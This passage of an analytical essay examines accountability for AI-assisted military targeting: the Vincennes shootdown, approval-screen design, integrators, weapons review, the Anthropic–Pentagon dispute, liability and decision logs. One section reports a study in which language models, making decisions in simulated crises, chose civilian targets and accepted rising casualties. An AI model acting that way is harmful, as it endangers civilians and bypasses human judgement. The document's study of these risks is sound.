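| Route | Inside a civilian air corridor 20 nautical miles wide | Off the centre line, and turning to attack |

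The false identification probably came from the way the equipment worked. An operator selected the aircraft's symbol as it left the airport and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The symbol moved with the aircraft, but the area the equipment was checking for identification signals did not, so it could have picked up a signal from a military aircraft on the ground. The signal appeared only briefly, but a crew member labelled the track "F-14" on the large screens, where the label did not show how weak the evidence was. One officer jumped up and called out that it might be a commercial aircraft. The captain, Will Rogers, raised a hand to show he had heard.

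The large screens could not show live altitude, which appeared as a number on small readouts at individual consoles. Cummings, citing a 1989 magazine article, adds that the display did not give the rate of change, so the crew had to work it out by comparing readings. In the last minute, a petty officer repeatedly reported that the aircraft was descending, although his own readout would have shown it climbing. Navy doctors suggested "scenario fulfillment", meaning that he was so sure of an attack that he unconsciously made the data fit. The captain's air-warfare adviser passed the reports on without checking the readout in front of him. Rogers, who had known about the aircraft for less than four minutes, decided to fire.

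A reused track number may also have caused confusion. Aegis first assigned the aircraft track number 4474, then switched to 4131, the number that a nearby frigate, USS Sides, was using. According to Hew and Cox, Rogers asked what 4474 was doing, but by then the number belonged to an American jet descending far away. The investigators rejected a track mix-up because no two aircraft had shared the number 4131, but that doesn't rule out a mistake over 4474. Their timeline shows someone on Vincennes calling up 4474 for five seconds about two minutes before the launch, when that track was 110 nautical miles away and flying at 448 knots. Vincennes later reported a speed of 445 knots, which is close enough to make a mix-up seem quite likely.

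The captain of Sides had decided that the aircraft was an airliner. He did not tell the crew of Vincennes, Cox writes, because he assumed that Aegis gave them a better picture than he had.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, concluded that Aegis had worked as designed, that no American had been negligent and that Rogers had acted prudently on the information he had. Fogarty also wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data. The report recommended no discipline, but it did recommend an option to show altitude on the large screens and a way to make the identification equipment follow the selected aircraft.

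Senior officers disagreed about the adviser. General George Crist, the regional commander, thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal and gave the adviser a letter of censure for not checking it. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that altitude alone would have been decisive and held Iran mainly responsible. The defense secretary withdrew the letter (Los Angeles Times, *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*). Rogers later received the Legion of Merit for his time in command, with a letter that praised the battle with the gunboats and did not mention the airliner (Los Angeles Times, *Rogers Steps Down as Vincennes Skipper*). In a 1996 settlement, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million over the shootdown (Iran-United States Claims Tribunal, 1996).

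The adviser could have read the right altitude at a glance, so Cummings oversimplifies in blaming the disaster on a poorly designed interface. Crowe noted that Aegis could not identify types of aircraft at all, although the summary by Kahn and colleagues suggests that it had identified this one as civilian. The crew missed correct numbers on small readouts while the largest screens in the room showed a wrong label. An arrow showing that the aircraft was climbing would have taken less than a second to read, and might well have made Rogers wait.

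### What each feature of a screen does

There are few public tests of individual screen features with targeting staff, so much of the evidence comes from accidents and from other fields.

The **default action** is what happens if the officer does nothing, or the option that the screen has already selected. Defaults have a large effect in other settings. For example, many more employees save for retirement when their employer enrols them automatically and lets them opt out. A default of "no strike" lets an overloaded officer leave a nomination unopened without killing anyone. This default takes none of her time, but some real targets will escape while their nominations wait.

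**Ranking.** A ranked list helps an officer look at the most valuable targets first. Annett and Giordano warn that such lists narrow what people consider before they start to deliberate. They state that early systems have already shown this, but give no figures. A good screen would let the officer sort the list in other ways, such as by the strength of the evidence or the risk to civilians, which takes seconds. One analyst could also review a sample of the low-ranked nominations once a shift, though this takes much longer than sorting.

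A confidence score of 0.94 may describe only a building's shape, so the screen should show separately how sure the system is about the object and how sure anyone is about its use. It could also show a track record, such as "41 of the last 50 nominations like this were correct". The operator can read that in a few seconds, but other staff must spend many hours checking which nominations were correct. Without those checks, a confidence display can lead operators to trust the system too much. West Point cadets trusted an AI more when researchers merely described it as tested.

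**Source and age.** If the label on Vincennes's screens had read "F-14: one brief signal, three minutes ago, not repeated", somebody might have questioned it. Hew argues that commanders can be moral agents only if they can find out whether the symbols in front of them are true, including whether the sensors work and people are using them properly. That may be too much for one busy person to check, but a commander can at least see the date and origin of each claim. Reading these takes seconds, while opening the original takes minutes. But a link to the evidence may not be enough. In a 1999 experiment that Cummings cites, 39 of 40 participants followed wrong computer directions although they could have checked them.

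**Alternatives and contrary evidence.** A British training card written with the defence ministry's science laboratory, *AI-Driven Command Decisions and Battlefield Recommendations*, recommends that systems highlight uncertainty and present other courses of action. It discusses an imaginary strike based on flawed data about civilians and offers no test results. Still, an officer can't weigh an objection that she never sees. The alternatives should include waiting and not attacking, so that she considers whether to strike as well as which weapon to use. Weighing them may take a minute or more. If the software raises a weak objection to every target, operators will learn to ignore objections.

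Requiring reasons only for refusals makes it easier to accept a recommendation than to refuse it, so officers should have to give reasons for both. This may also reduce automation bias, as accountability did among students in a flight simulator study. At 30 seconds each, written reasons for 300 decisions take two and a half hours. Choosing from a menu of ready-made reasons is much faster, but an officer can pick one without thinking. A reasonable compromise is to require one sentence naming the piece of evidence that persuaded the officer.

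**Pause and escalation.** An officer with doubts needs a way to pause the decision and ask someone, without having to reject the target. Annett and Giordano propose compulsory human checkpoints once risk passes a set threshold. A pause can take minutes or hours, so it suits planned attacks much better than missile defence. It also helps only if someone uses it to check something. Rogers had planned to fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away, but held off when it reached that point. The altitudes he heard were correct until the aircraft was about 15 miles away. Reports of a descent followed, and his adviser did not check them against the readout.

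**Visible ownership.** The screen can show who did each step and what that person examined. Cummings recommends involving as few people as possible, because people feel less responsible in groups. But targeting needs several checks, and one tired officer would do them less well than four specialists. Naming a person for each check keeps the specialists and makes it harder for each to assume that another has done the work. The software can fill in the names, so this takes almost no time. On the Vincennes, Rogers relied on his adviser, who relied on the petty officer. Crowe later recommended that a senior air-defence officer confirm any important report that arrives just before firing. Recording what each person examined also helps investigators, who could not establish what Rogers and his adviser had called up on their consoles.

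### Dividing moral decisions between people and machines

A screen can help only if the right person is looking at it at the right moment. Van Diggelen and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO describe ten "team design patterns" for dividing work between people and machines. They define a moral decision as one that affects human values, such as life or privacy. They want people to make all such decisions, though a machine may carry out one that a person made earlier.

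The main example is a surveillance drone that may come across civilians. Flying low gives a better view of the area but invades people's privacy. The table groups the ten patterns and adds a weakness of each.

| Patterns | Who does what | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | The machine does tasks with no moral content, and a person does the moral ones | Somebody has to tell them apart |
| 3 | A person and a machine work on a moral task together, as in decision support | The machine influences the person |
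| 4 and 5 | A person watches the machine and, in pattern 5, takes over when a moral question arises, for instance when civilians appear | The person has to notice in time |
| 6 and 7 | One or more people decide beforehand, for instance by banning low flight over civilians, and the machine obeys | Circumstances may change |
| 8 | People decide beforehand and again at the last moment | It needs the most human time |
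| 9 | The machine decides, using a model of human values | The model may be wrong |
| 10 | The machine recognises a moral question and hands it to a person | The machine may fail to recognise it |

Van Diggelen and colleagues prefer to settle as much as possible beforehand, when people have time to think, and to keep a way to change the plan later. They tested the general idea, though not the individual patterns, with eight soldiers who walked on a treadmill through a virtual search-and-rescue mission with unarmed, dog-shaped robots. Several soldiers wanted meaningful control but did not want to approve many of the robots' actions. They also felt less in control when they could not tell what a robot out of sight was doing. Because the trial was so small and involved no weapons, it can suggest design ideas but cannot prove that a pattern works.

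The patterns are useful because they make designers write down who decides what, and when. They are less helpful for decision support. Van Diggelen and colleagues also hold that a machine must not do anything on its own that influences the outcome of a moral decision. Taken literally, this would rule out pattern 3, because software that ranks targets exists to influence which ones people attack. Ranking buildings becomes a moral task if nobody looks below the top twenty, even though it may look like a technical one.

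### When a confirm button gives control

Madeleine Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone takes its name from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a person absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation. Van Diggelen and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that suddenly hands control to its driver in a difficult situation. The driver is formally in charge when the car crashes, but had neither the time nor the information to prevent it.

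A confirm button could put the lieutenant colonel in the same position, depending partly on whether she can really refuse. Her refusal has to stop the strike, and it must not damage her career or take far more work than approval. She also needs evidence that could change her mind, and enough time to consider it.

Her superiors can test this with planted errors. Suppose she approves 95 per cent of correct nominations and also 95 per cent of false ones. A program that discarded one nomination in twenty at random would do just as well, so she shares the blame for the outcome but has almost no control over it. If she approves 90 per cent of the correct ones and 40 per cent of the false ones, her review makes a real difference. With 100 false nominations among 1,000, she approves 40 false ones instead of 95, but also rejects 45 more correct ones.

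*Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* (2025) argues that a weapon can be under meaningful human control even with nobody in the loop to press a confirm button, if it extends the user's will rather than replacing it. This is convincing when a commander has chosen a clear target in a place she understands, as with a torpedo fired at a warship. It is less convincing for a ranked list of targets, because the software suggests whom to attack before she has formed her own intention.

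The Vincennes case fits Elish's idea only partly. The investigators cleared the machine and attributed the disaster mainly to stress and human error, including mistakes by a junior sailor who had worked with a poor display. But nobody was punished, the only censure did not last, and both the captain and the technology kept their reputations. Although the families could point to mistakes by several people and to a badly designed screen, the United States held no American to account for either.

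### One approval screen, designed twice

In the bad design, the lieutenant colonel opens nomination 47 of 212. She sees a map with a red diamond labelled "ENEMY COMMAND POST 0.94" and a bomb that the software has already chosen. A large green "Approve" button is highlighted, while a small grey "Reject" button opens a form for a written explanation. The link to the evidence leads to a partner's network that she has no permission to use. A clock counts down from 60 seconds, and if it reaches zero the nomination goes forward as approved. Small print under the buttons reads "By approving, you confirm that you have verified this target." She can't verify it, so her confirmation can only serve as evidence against her later.

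In the good design, the same nomination opens with the words "Possible command post, use not confirmed" and a photograph dated 14 months ago. Beside it are two short lists. The evidence for an attack is the building's shape, which the model detected, and one radio call intercepted yesterday. The evidence against is an old record that lists the site as a school, and the lack of military vehicles in the photograph. Each item has a date and a source, and a mark shows whether it came from the model.

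The names of the people who worked on the file appear below the lists. A captain examined the radio call, while the lawyer and the harm analyst "relied on the file". The "Approve", "Reject" and "Hold and ask" buttons are the same size, and none is preselected. "Hold and ask" sends the file and the operator's question to a named intelligence officer. "Approve" stays locked until the operator has opened the school record, and she must write one sentence explaining her decision to approve or reject. The clock shows when the target is likely to move, or that there is no known deadline. If time runs out, the nomination lapses and no action follows.

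The good screen is much slower. At four minutes per decision, she can make 120 in an eight-hour shift without breaks, so 212 nominations need a second approver or a second day. On the bad screen she could finish all of them in about three and a half hours. Her superiors have to choose between the two speeds. The good screen can also fail. If the school opened last month and no record mentions it, the list of evidence against the strike will be shorter and she may approve it. She would then have a good excuse, and investigators would need to question the people who keep the records.

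## Builders, integrators and suppliers

Like the people who keep records of schools, the people who build and approve the software make choices that affect a strike long before the lieutenant colonel opens a nomination. They choose the pictures used to train the model, write the software's requirements, test it, review its legality, accept it into service and change it afterwards. Most of them have weeks or months to think, while she may have only a few minutes.

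### Decisions made before the operator sits down

The table follows a model that mistakes a school for an enemy command post. It is simplified, and the job titles differ between forces.

| Decision | Who usually makes it | What that person can foresee | Where to record it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting requirements | The office that wants the software, with procurement staff | A demand to find nearly every command post will also produce more false ones | Requirements document and contract |
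| Choosing training data | The developer, often using the force's own images | A model that has seen few schools may confuse them with barracks | A data sheet listing sources, dates and regions |
| Fitting the software into a headquarters | Engineers, project managers and trainers | The word "possible" may disappear when a label moves to the map | Design file and training notes |
| Testing | A test office or contractor | Error rates in the conditions tested, and which conditions are missing | Test report |
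| Legal review | Military lawyers | Uses that would be unlawful, given the test results | Written opinion, with conditions |
| Accepting it into service | A senior officer or official | Differences between the tested use and the planned one | Signed acceptance, listing known faults |
| Changing it later | The developer, or staff who adjust its settings | Old test results may no longer apply | Version log and a new test report |

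These people could have foreseen this kind of mistake, though not a strike on this particular school. For example, an official might require the software to find 95 of every 100 command posts but forget to limit false alarms. Even without knowing where the software would be used, the official could foresee that a developer could meet that requirement with a model that labels half the buildings in a town as command posts.

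Human control is arguably clearest at this early stage. One decision about training data affects every later target nomination, and an engineer who adds photographs of 5,000 schools may prevent more errors than a shift of reviewers. The engineer can also stop and ask for advice without letting a target escape. But a system is easiest to change when people know least about how it will behave, a trade-off David Collingridge described for technology in general in 1980. The engineer may not know which country the force will fight in. Early control therefore has to come with a duty to review the system once it is in use.

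The Global Commission on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain, an expert body initiated by the Dutch government in 2023, took a similar view in its 2025 report, *Responsible by Design*. It recommended that states build legal and ethical requirements into military AI from the start, apply them throughout a system's life, and keep people responsible for decisions. That is the right approach, but it needs someone with the power to stop a project that fails those requirements. *Integrators at war* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2026) criticises a 2024 blueprint from the related summit series and other frameworks for describing good outcomes without explaining how developers, integrators or users should achieve them.

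### Integrators

Müller and colleagues focus mainly on integrators, the people who fit an AI system into an existing organisation. They include project managers, engineers, lawyers and interface specialists. Integrators tell developers what the work involves and teach users what the output means, so they are best placed to notice when the two groups interpret an output differently. For example, a developer may know that a score of 0.94 describes only the shape of a building, while a commander reads it as the chance that the building is a command post.

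One of the article's examples doesn't involve AI. Senior American officials discussed a coming attack on Yemen in a group on Signal, a messaging app, and accidentally included a journalist. The encryption worked, but one official's phone had stored the wrong number after an automatic contact suggestion. Müller and colleagues think trained integrators would have spotted the danger of using an ordinary phone that updated its own contacts to plan an attack.

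The article recommends that integrators join a project before anyone builds the model. They would help to write the specification, explain to developers how the headquarters works, train the users, and plan for maintenance and emergency shutdowns. An earlier version, *Integrators at War* (2025), observes that people tend to blame either "design faults" or "user error" and overlook the integration work between design and use. The Vincennes investigators came close to this pattern when they mainly blamed human error. The ship's large screens did not show live altitude, which is the kind of problem an integrator should catch.

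Integrators often lack the power to fix the problems they notice. Their users may be generals or ministers, who can overrule them, or fire them if they are outside consultants. Müller and colleagues warn that this imbalance can keep integrators silent about risks. A force could reduce the problem by letting integrators record objections that the accepting officer must answer in writing. An officer who overrules a warning that the map drops the word "possible" is accountable for that choice, but the integrator is accountable if they noticed the omission and told nobody.

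The article gives a conceptual account of decisions to go to war, without measurements. Its points about rank and silence apply just as well to a targeting headquarters. It also raises the difficulty that nobody can check whether a war that an AI recommended was necessary. This is less of a problem in targeting, where staff can often find out whether a building was a school. Integrators of targeting software therefore have a much weaker excuse for failing to collect the software's mistakes and report them to the developer.

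### Legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, requires states to review any "new weapon, means or method of warfare" they study, develop, acquire or adopt, and to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol but reviews weapons under its own policy. The treaty does not prescribe a procedure or require states to publish their conclusions, so outsiders seldom see a review.

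Lawyers disagree about whether Article 36 covers decision support. A narrow reading excludes it because software that ranks buildings, for example, injures nobody until a person orders a strike. On a broader reading, a "means or method of warfare" includes software that helps decide whom a force attacks. Müller and colleagues lean towards the broader reading and say that even software advising on whether to start a war should arguably be subject to the same rules as weapons.

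The broader reading makes little sense for a program that schedules fuel deliveries but more for a tool that nominates targets, because adopting such a tool can change whom a force kills at least as much as adopting a new missile can. A state can review a targeting tool without settling what the treaty means. Doing the review seems wise, since the one under Directive 3000.09 mostly leaves such tools out.

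Nobody can determine in advance everything an AI system will do, so Müller and colleagues doubt that a legal review can be conclusive. A lawyer can still approve a tool for particular uses. For instance, the legal opinion could allow staff to use a model to search for armoured vehicles in open country but forbid them to treat its output as positive identification of a building. The rules of engagement would then need to include those conditions, because the lieutenant colonel may never read the opinion.

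### What model evaluation can show a legal adviser

A legal adviser needs to know how often a tool is wrong, and a test that finds no errors does not prove that the error rate is zero. Suppose testers show a model 300 schools and it labels none of them a command post. When a test finds no errors in *n* independent cases, the tester can be about 95 per cent confident that the true error rate is below 3/*n*, which here is 1 per cent. In a region with 5,000 schools, an error rate of 1 per cent would put 50 of them on the target list. To lower the limit to 0.1 per cent, the testers would need about 3,000 schools without a mistake, and those schools would have to resemble the ones in the region.

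The adviser should also ask how many planted errors staff miss when they use the tool, because testing the model alone doesn't measure this.

Language models are harder to test because they can give an almost unlimited range of answers. Toby Drinkall's *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) tried to measure their behaviour by having three models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1, make the decisions in 90 simulated crises set in three regions. The study counted the civilian and dual-use targets each model chose and estimated the civilian casualties it would accept.

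All three models chose some civilian targets, with breach rates ranging from 16.7 to 66.7 per cent. Llama chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, nearly four times Gemini's 0.90. The average casualty value of the models' strikes also rose as a crisis went on, from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

These figures don't predict what would happen in a real headquarters. The models made the decisions themselves instead of advising an officer, they had no special military training, and newer models have since replaced all three. If the 90 simulations were spread evenly, each model had only ten runs in each region. The method is more useful than the figures because a force could run candidate models through hundreds of similar crises before buying one. Whoever then chose the more dangerous model would have to explain why.

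### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Suppliers know things about their models that a buyer's tests may miss, and some want to restrict how buyers use them. In 2026, a dispute over such restrictions became public between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the maker of Claude.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms for military users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to drop all its restrictions. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" provision into every AI services contract. Axios'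 *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reported that the Pentagon was pressing four leading AI companies to accept such terms.

Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet reliably carry out lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible.

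Pentagon officials feared that a supplier could veto their operations. *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a December 2025 conversation in which Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, asked Amodei about a hypothetical hypersonic missile attack on the United States. Amodei's answer outraged Michael, who later told the court that Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to call them in real time for an exception to their limits. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Media reports linked the executive's questions to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei assured the Pentagon that the company did not object to Claude's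 use in the operation.

On February 24, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". Otherwise, the Pentagon would label the company a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could no longer do business with the company. OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*). Yet on March 4, a day after Hegseth formally signed the supply chain risk designation, Michael told Amodei "I think we are very close here" in an email about new contract language.

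Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two procurement laws. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for the company on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it a fair process. She also held that the company did not meet the definition in one of the two laws, which concerns adversaries who might sabotage or subvert a system.

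On September 25, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the second law, which dates from 2018. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that the law requires no bad motive and "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had not meant the law to cover a contractor that openly enforces limits the government dislikes. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its reading of the law.

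The September ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). The court does not appear to have answered by late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to agree to a rehearing because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

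### What a supplier controls

The two courts emphasised different stages of a model's life. Lin found that Anthropic could not view the Pentagon's prompts, or access, alter or shut down a deployed model. The government had retreated from its earlier claim that Anthropic had a back door. The two prohibitions existed only in the contract, and the company had no technical means of enforcing them. A deployed model does not change by itself, so updating it means replacing it with a newly trained one.

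The appeals judges replied that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon cannot rely on AI systems "trapped in amber". Anthropic had no control over a model during a strike, but it had a great deal of control over the next version.

A supplier can answer for how it trained a model, what it knew about the model's weaknesses and whether it disclosed them, but it can hardly answer for failing to stop a target nomination it couldn't see. According to the California court, the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test each new version of Claude before approving it for operations, and Anthropic neither runs nor supervises those tests. The officials who approve a new version therefore answer for relying on it.

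### Whether a supplier may set limits

The best argument for the Pentagon is that a president, whom voters can remove, should decide how a country fights, rather than the head of a software company, whom they can't. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the operational uncertainty created when a supplier of essential AI reserves control over lawful military uses. If a headquarters used five models from companies with five different lists of forbidden tasks, the lieutenant colonel might discover a restriction in the middle of an operation, and it would be absurd to require her to telephone a company during a missile attack.

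A limit agreed in advance differs from a telephone call because the force can read it before signing and buy another product if it doesn't like the terms. Lin noted that nobody disputed the Pentagon's freedom to choose its suppliers, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch.

"Any lawful use" also doesn't address whether the product is good enough for the use. The law may allow an army to drive a lorry over a bridge, but the army still needs to know how much weight the bridge can carry. Anthropic made a similar argument about reliability. But it also defended its limits as deeply held values, and the government has a better claim than a supplier to settle a moral disagreement about war. A fair arrangement would let suppliers set limits in advance based on what their products can do, and let the government refuse to buy without punishing the company for saying no.

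Neither of Anthropic's prohibitions would have done much to protect the school. Both sides accepted that the military could use Claude for many other tasks, and a tool that ranks buildings for an officer to approve is probably not lethal autonomous warfare. The dispute matters to decision support mainly because it bears on what officials had been warned about. In a January email, Amodei explained the company's proposals by pointing to the models' capabilities, edge cases and failure modes. If the Pentagon later used Claude for autonomous attacks and it failed in one of those ways, officials could hardly claim to be surprised.

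A supplier that accepts "any lawful use" lets the force decide how to use its model, but it should still have to disclose the weaknesses it knows about. Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. A company in that position might also disclose less about what its model does badly, which would leave the lieutenant colonel with one fewer way of learning that the model confuses schools with command posts.

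### Whether developers can be liable

Courts have punished suppliers for war crimes. In 1946 a British military court convicted Bruno Tesch, whose firm supplied the poison gas Zyklon B, and his deputy, Karl Weinbacher, because they knew the SS was using the gas to kill people in concentration camps. A software engineer whose model confuses schools with barracks has no such knowledge. Prosecutors would probably need evidence that the engineer sabotaged the model or knew the buyer was using it to commit crimes, since ordinary carelessness rarely makes anyone guilty of a war crime.

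Victims' families also have little chance of winning compensation from developers in American courts. After the Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner, relatives of the dead sued the United States and companies that had helped to build Aegis. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed both sets of claims, reasoning that in combat nobody owes a duty of reasonable care to the people targeted by authorised military force. The same reasoning would leave the parents of the children in the school, in the example of the false command post, without a case against the software company, even if the company had tested its model badly.

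American soldiers injured by faulty equipment have a slightly better chance of a successful claim against the supplier. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court protected military contractors from claims over design defects on three conditions. The government must have approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment must have matched them, and the supplier must have warned the government about any dangers that the supplier knew of and the government did not. The last condition gives suppliers a good reason to disclose those dangers. It is less clear how the first two apply to a trained model, because a specification can state how often the model should be right but not what it should learn.

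For now the contract is the more practical way to hold a developer accountable. It can require the developer to keep each version of a model, report errors that other customers find, and send engineers to answer an investigator's questions. It can also allow the buyer to withhold payment if the developer hid a known fault. These terms would not compensate the families, but they would prevent the developer from treating the strike as solely the army's responsibility.

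### Whether responsibility is shared or dissolved

One person's responsibility for a harm does not shrink because others are also responsible, though people sometimes talk as if it does. If a mechanic fails to repair a lorry's brakes and its driver races through a village, they can both be fully to blame for the crash. Similarly, finding fault with a tester does not excuse a lieutenant colonel who ignored a photograph of a playground.

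Responsibility can still get lost among the many people in a large organisation, which Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss as the problem of many hands. This is most likely when everyone has the same vague duty, such as ensuring that AI is "responsible", and less likely when each person has a specific question to answer. After the strike on the school, an investigator could ask the official why the requirements set no limit on false alarms, the engineer why the training data included so few schools, the tester why every test took place in the desert, and the lieutenant colonel why she approved the strike without opening the old record.

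Suppose instead that the lawyer, the accepting officer and the lieutenant colonel all reply that they relied on the test report. The report covers only vehicles, and on its last page the tester warned against using the results for buildings. The tester can point to that warning, but the accepting officer has no good answer, because only that officer had both the report and the plan to use the model on buildings. Whoever signs for acceptance should therefore have to list every untested planned use and either forbid it or answer for allowing it.

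## Records and investigations

An investigator can ask the accepting officer about the tester's warning only if somebody kept the test report. Suppose the inquiry into the strike on the school begins eight months later. By then the supplier has replaced the model twice, the analyst has moved to another unit, and the lieutenant colonel sincerely remembers studying the file for several minutes. Investigators can check her account only if the software saved what it displayed and what she did.

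### Reconstructing a decision

Investigators usually work backwards from the coordinates that the weapon used to the approval that contained them, and then through the target file to the nomination and the data behind it. If they have the original inputs and the same version of the model, they can run it again to see whether it still scores the building at 0.94. They can also change one thing, for instance by adding a recent photograph of the playground. If the score falls sharply, the missing photograph mattered, and they should question whoever was meant to supply it. If the score hardly changes, they should look harder at how the developer trained the model.

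Reruns provide weaker evidence when the system is a language model, because it can answer the same question differently each time. Investigators so need the exact words the officer read, the question she typed and any documents the model retrieved.

| Record | What investigators cannot establish without it |
|---|---|
| Model version and settings | Whether the test results applied to this model, and whether the one now in use has the same fault |
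| Inputs, with their sources and dates | Whether the model misread good data or correctly read a record that was ten years old |
| Output and confidence score | Whether the software was wrong or somebody misread it, and whether the score passed the threshold |
| What the screen showed | Whether a warning stored in the system ever reached the officer |
| Who acted, and when | Whether she approved the strike or a countdown did, and how long she looked |
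| Stated reasons | What persuaded her at the time, as opposed to what she now believes persuaded her |
| Rules and thresholds then in force | Whether she broke a rule or followed one that somebody changed afterwards |

Forces can easily forget to record the screen, as happened on the Vincennes. A recording can prove that a warning was displayed, but not that the operator read it. Timestamps can help establish whether she did. If she opened a three-page file at 10:04:11 and approved it at 10:04:20, she had only nine seconds and did not read it all. But the two times may come from different systems, and if the clock that recorded the opening was 30 seconds fast, she actually had 39 seconds.

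A force should also keep the nominations that people rejected, because otherwise nobody can work out how often the model was wrong or whether reviewers caught its errors. These records need little storage. Five one-megabyte screen images for each of 1,000 nominations a day come to 5 gigabytes, which would fit on a phone. Secrecy is a harder problem, because a complete log gathers in one place the sources an enemy would most like to find. Allies may also refuse to let another country keep copies of their intelligence. The Cove's commander could have logged the partner's score of 0.94, but probably not the sixteen hours of work behind it.

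### Incident repositories and named duties

Each log covers one decision, so someone has to compare logs to notice that three headquarters have made the same mistake. The Senate committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would create a "centralized incident reporting repository" (quoted in Breaking Defense, 2026). According to the Arms Control Association, it would hold data on system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The draft would also require systems to record how they selected targets. The House Armed Services Committee has proposed an AI "Incident and Vulnerability Reporting Program". The proposal is in the cybersecurity part of the committee's text, so the programme might focus more on hacking than on mistaken strikes. Neither the Senate draft nor the House proposal was law by early December.

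Near misses may be the most useful entries, because they reveal errors without anyone being killed. If an analyst in one headquarters cancels a strike after discovering that a building listed as a barracks is now a school, every other headquarters using the same database should hear about it that day. Civil aviation has collected such reports for decades. The American system, run by NASA, gives people who report their own honest mistakes some protection from penalties, and a military repository would probably need something similar.

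The Senate's categories may leave a gap, though. If software correctly warns that a record is old and staff ignore the warning, the system has neither failed nor behaved in an unintended way, and if the strike goes ahead, it isn't a near miss either. A repository that tracks only machine behaviour could therefore miss the error that matters most. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, who argues that a force can't tell whether AI tools are making things better or worse if it doesn't assess the effects of its AI-assisted operations. That assessment has to include how people used the tools.

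A more ambitious idea is to build a responsibility matrix into the logs. The matrix is a table, common in project management, that lists each task with the person who does it, the person who answers for it and anyone they must consult. In a targeting system, the entry for an old photograph could name the post responsible for replacing it and the deadline. If nobody held that post, the vacancy would be visible before the strike. A bill from Senator Adam Schiff, described in Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026), would partly achieve this for semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons by mandating a clear chain of command and requiring systems to distinguish human actions from machine actions.

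A matrix can also mislead if the software fills in the lieutenant colonel's name beside "verified the target" when she had no access to the evidence. The log would then make it easier to use her as a moral crumple zone, blaming her for an error she could not have caught. Each entry should therefore record whether the named person had the time and access to do the task.

### Why a log does not hold anyone accountable

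Filler, in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, distinguishes accountability from traceability, the technical ability to reconstruct from logs and data how a system reached an output. A perfect log can show that a captain dismissed a warning after four seconds, but someone with authority over him still has to read it, decide whether four seconds was reasonable and act on that decision.

Filler sees some value in logs and argues that AI may make decisions easier to trace. Decisions made by people under stress have always been hard to reconstruct, whereas software can record the information it considered and the options it rejected. That is a good point, but the software records its own steps and the officer's clicks, not her reasoning.

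The chapter goes further and claims that any accountability gap comes from a deliberate or negligent institutional choice, never from the technology. This claim seems too strong for an error that nobody could have foreseen, but it is much more convincing when an institution has the records and does nothing with them.

Logs can also shift blame towards people lower in the hierarchy. Filler describes how senior leaders may claim they lacked knowledge or control, which concentrates accountability below them. An approval screen records an operator's actions to the second, but nobody may have recorded the meeting where a general asked for 1,000 targets by Saturday. A force that logs approvals should also log the orders that determine how quickly operators must give them.

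### Who investigates, and what can follow

The table gives a simplified version of American practice.

| Inquiry | Who usually starts it | What it decides | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian harm assessment | The command running the operation | Whether the force probably harmed civilians | Acknowledgement, payment or a fuller inquiry |
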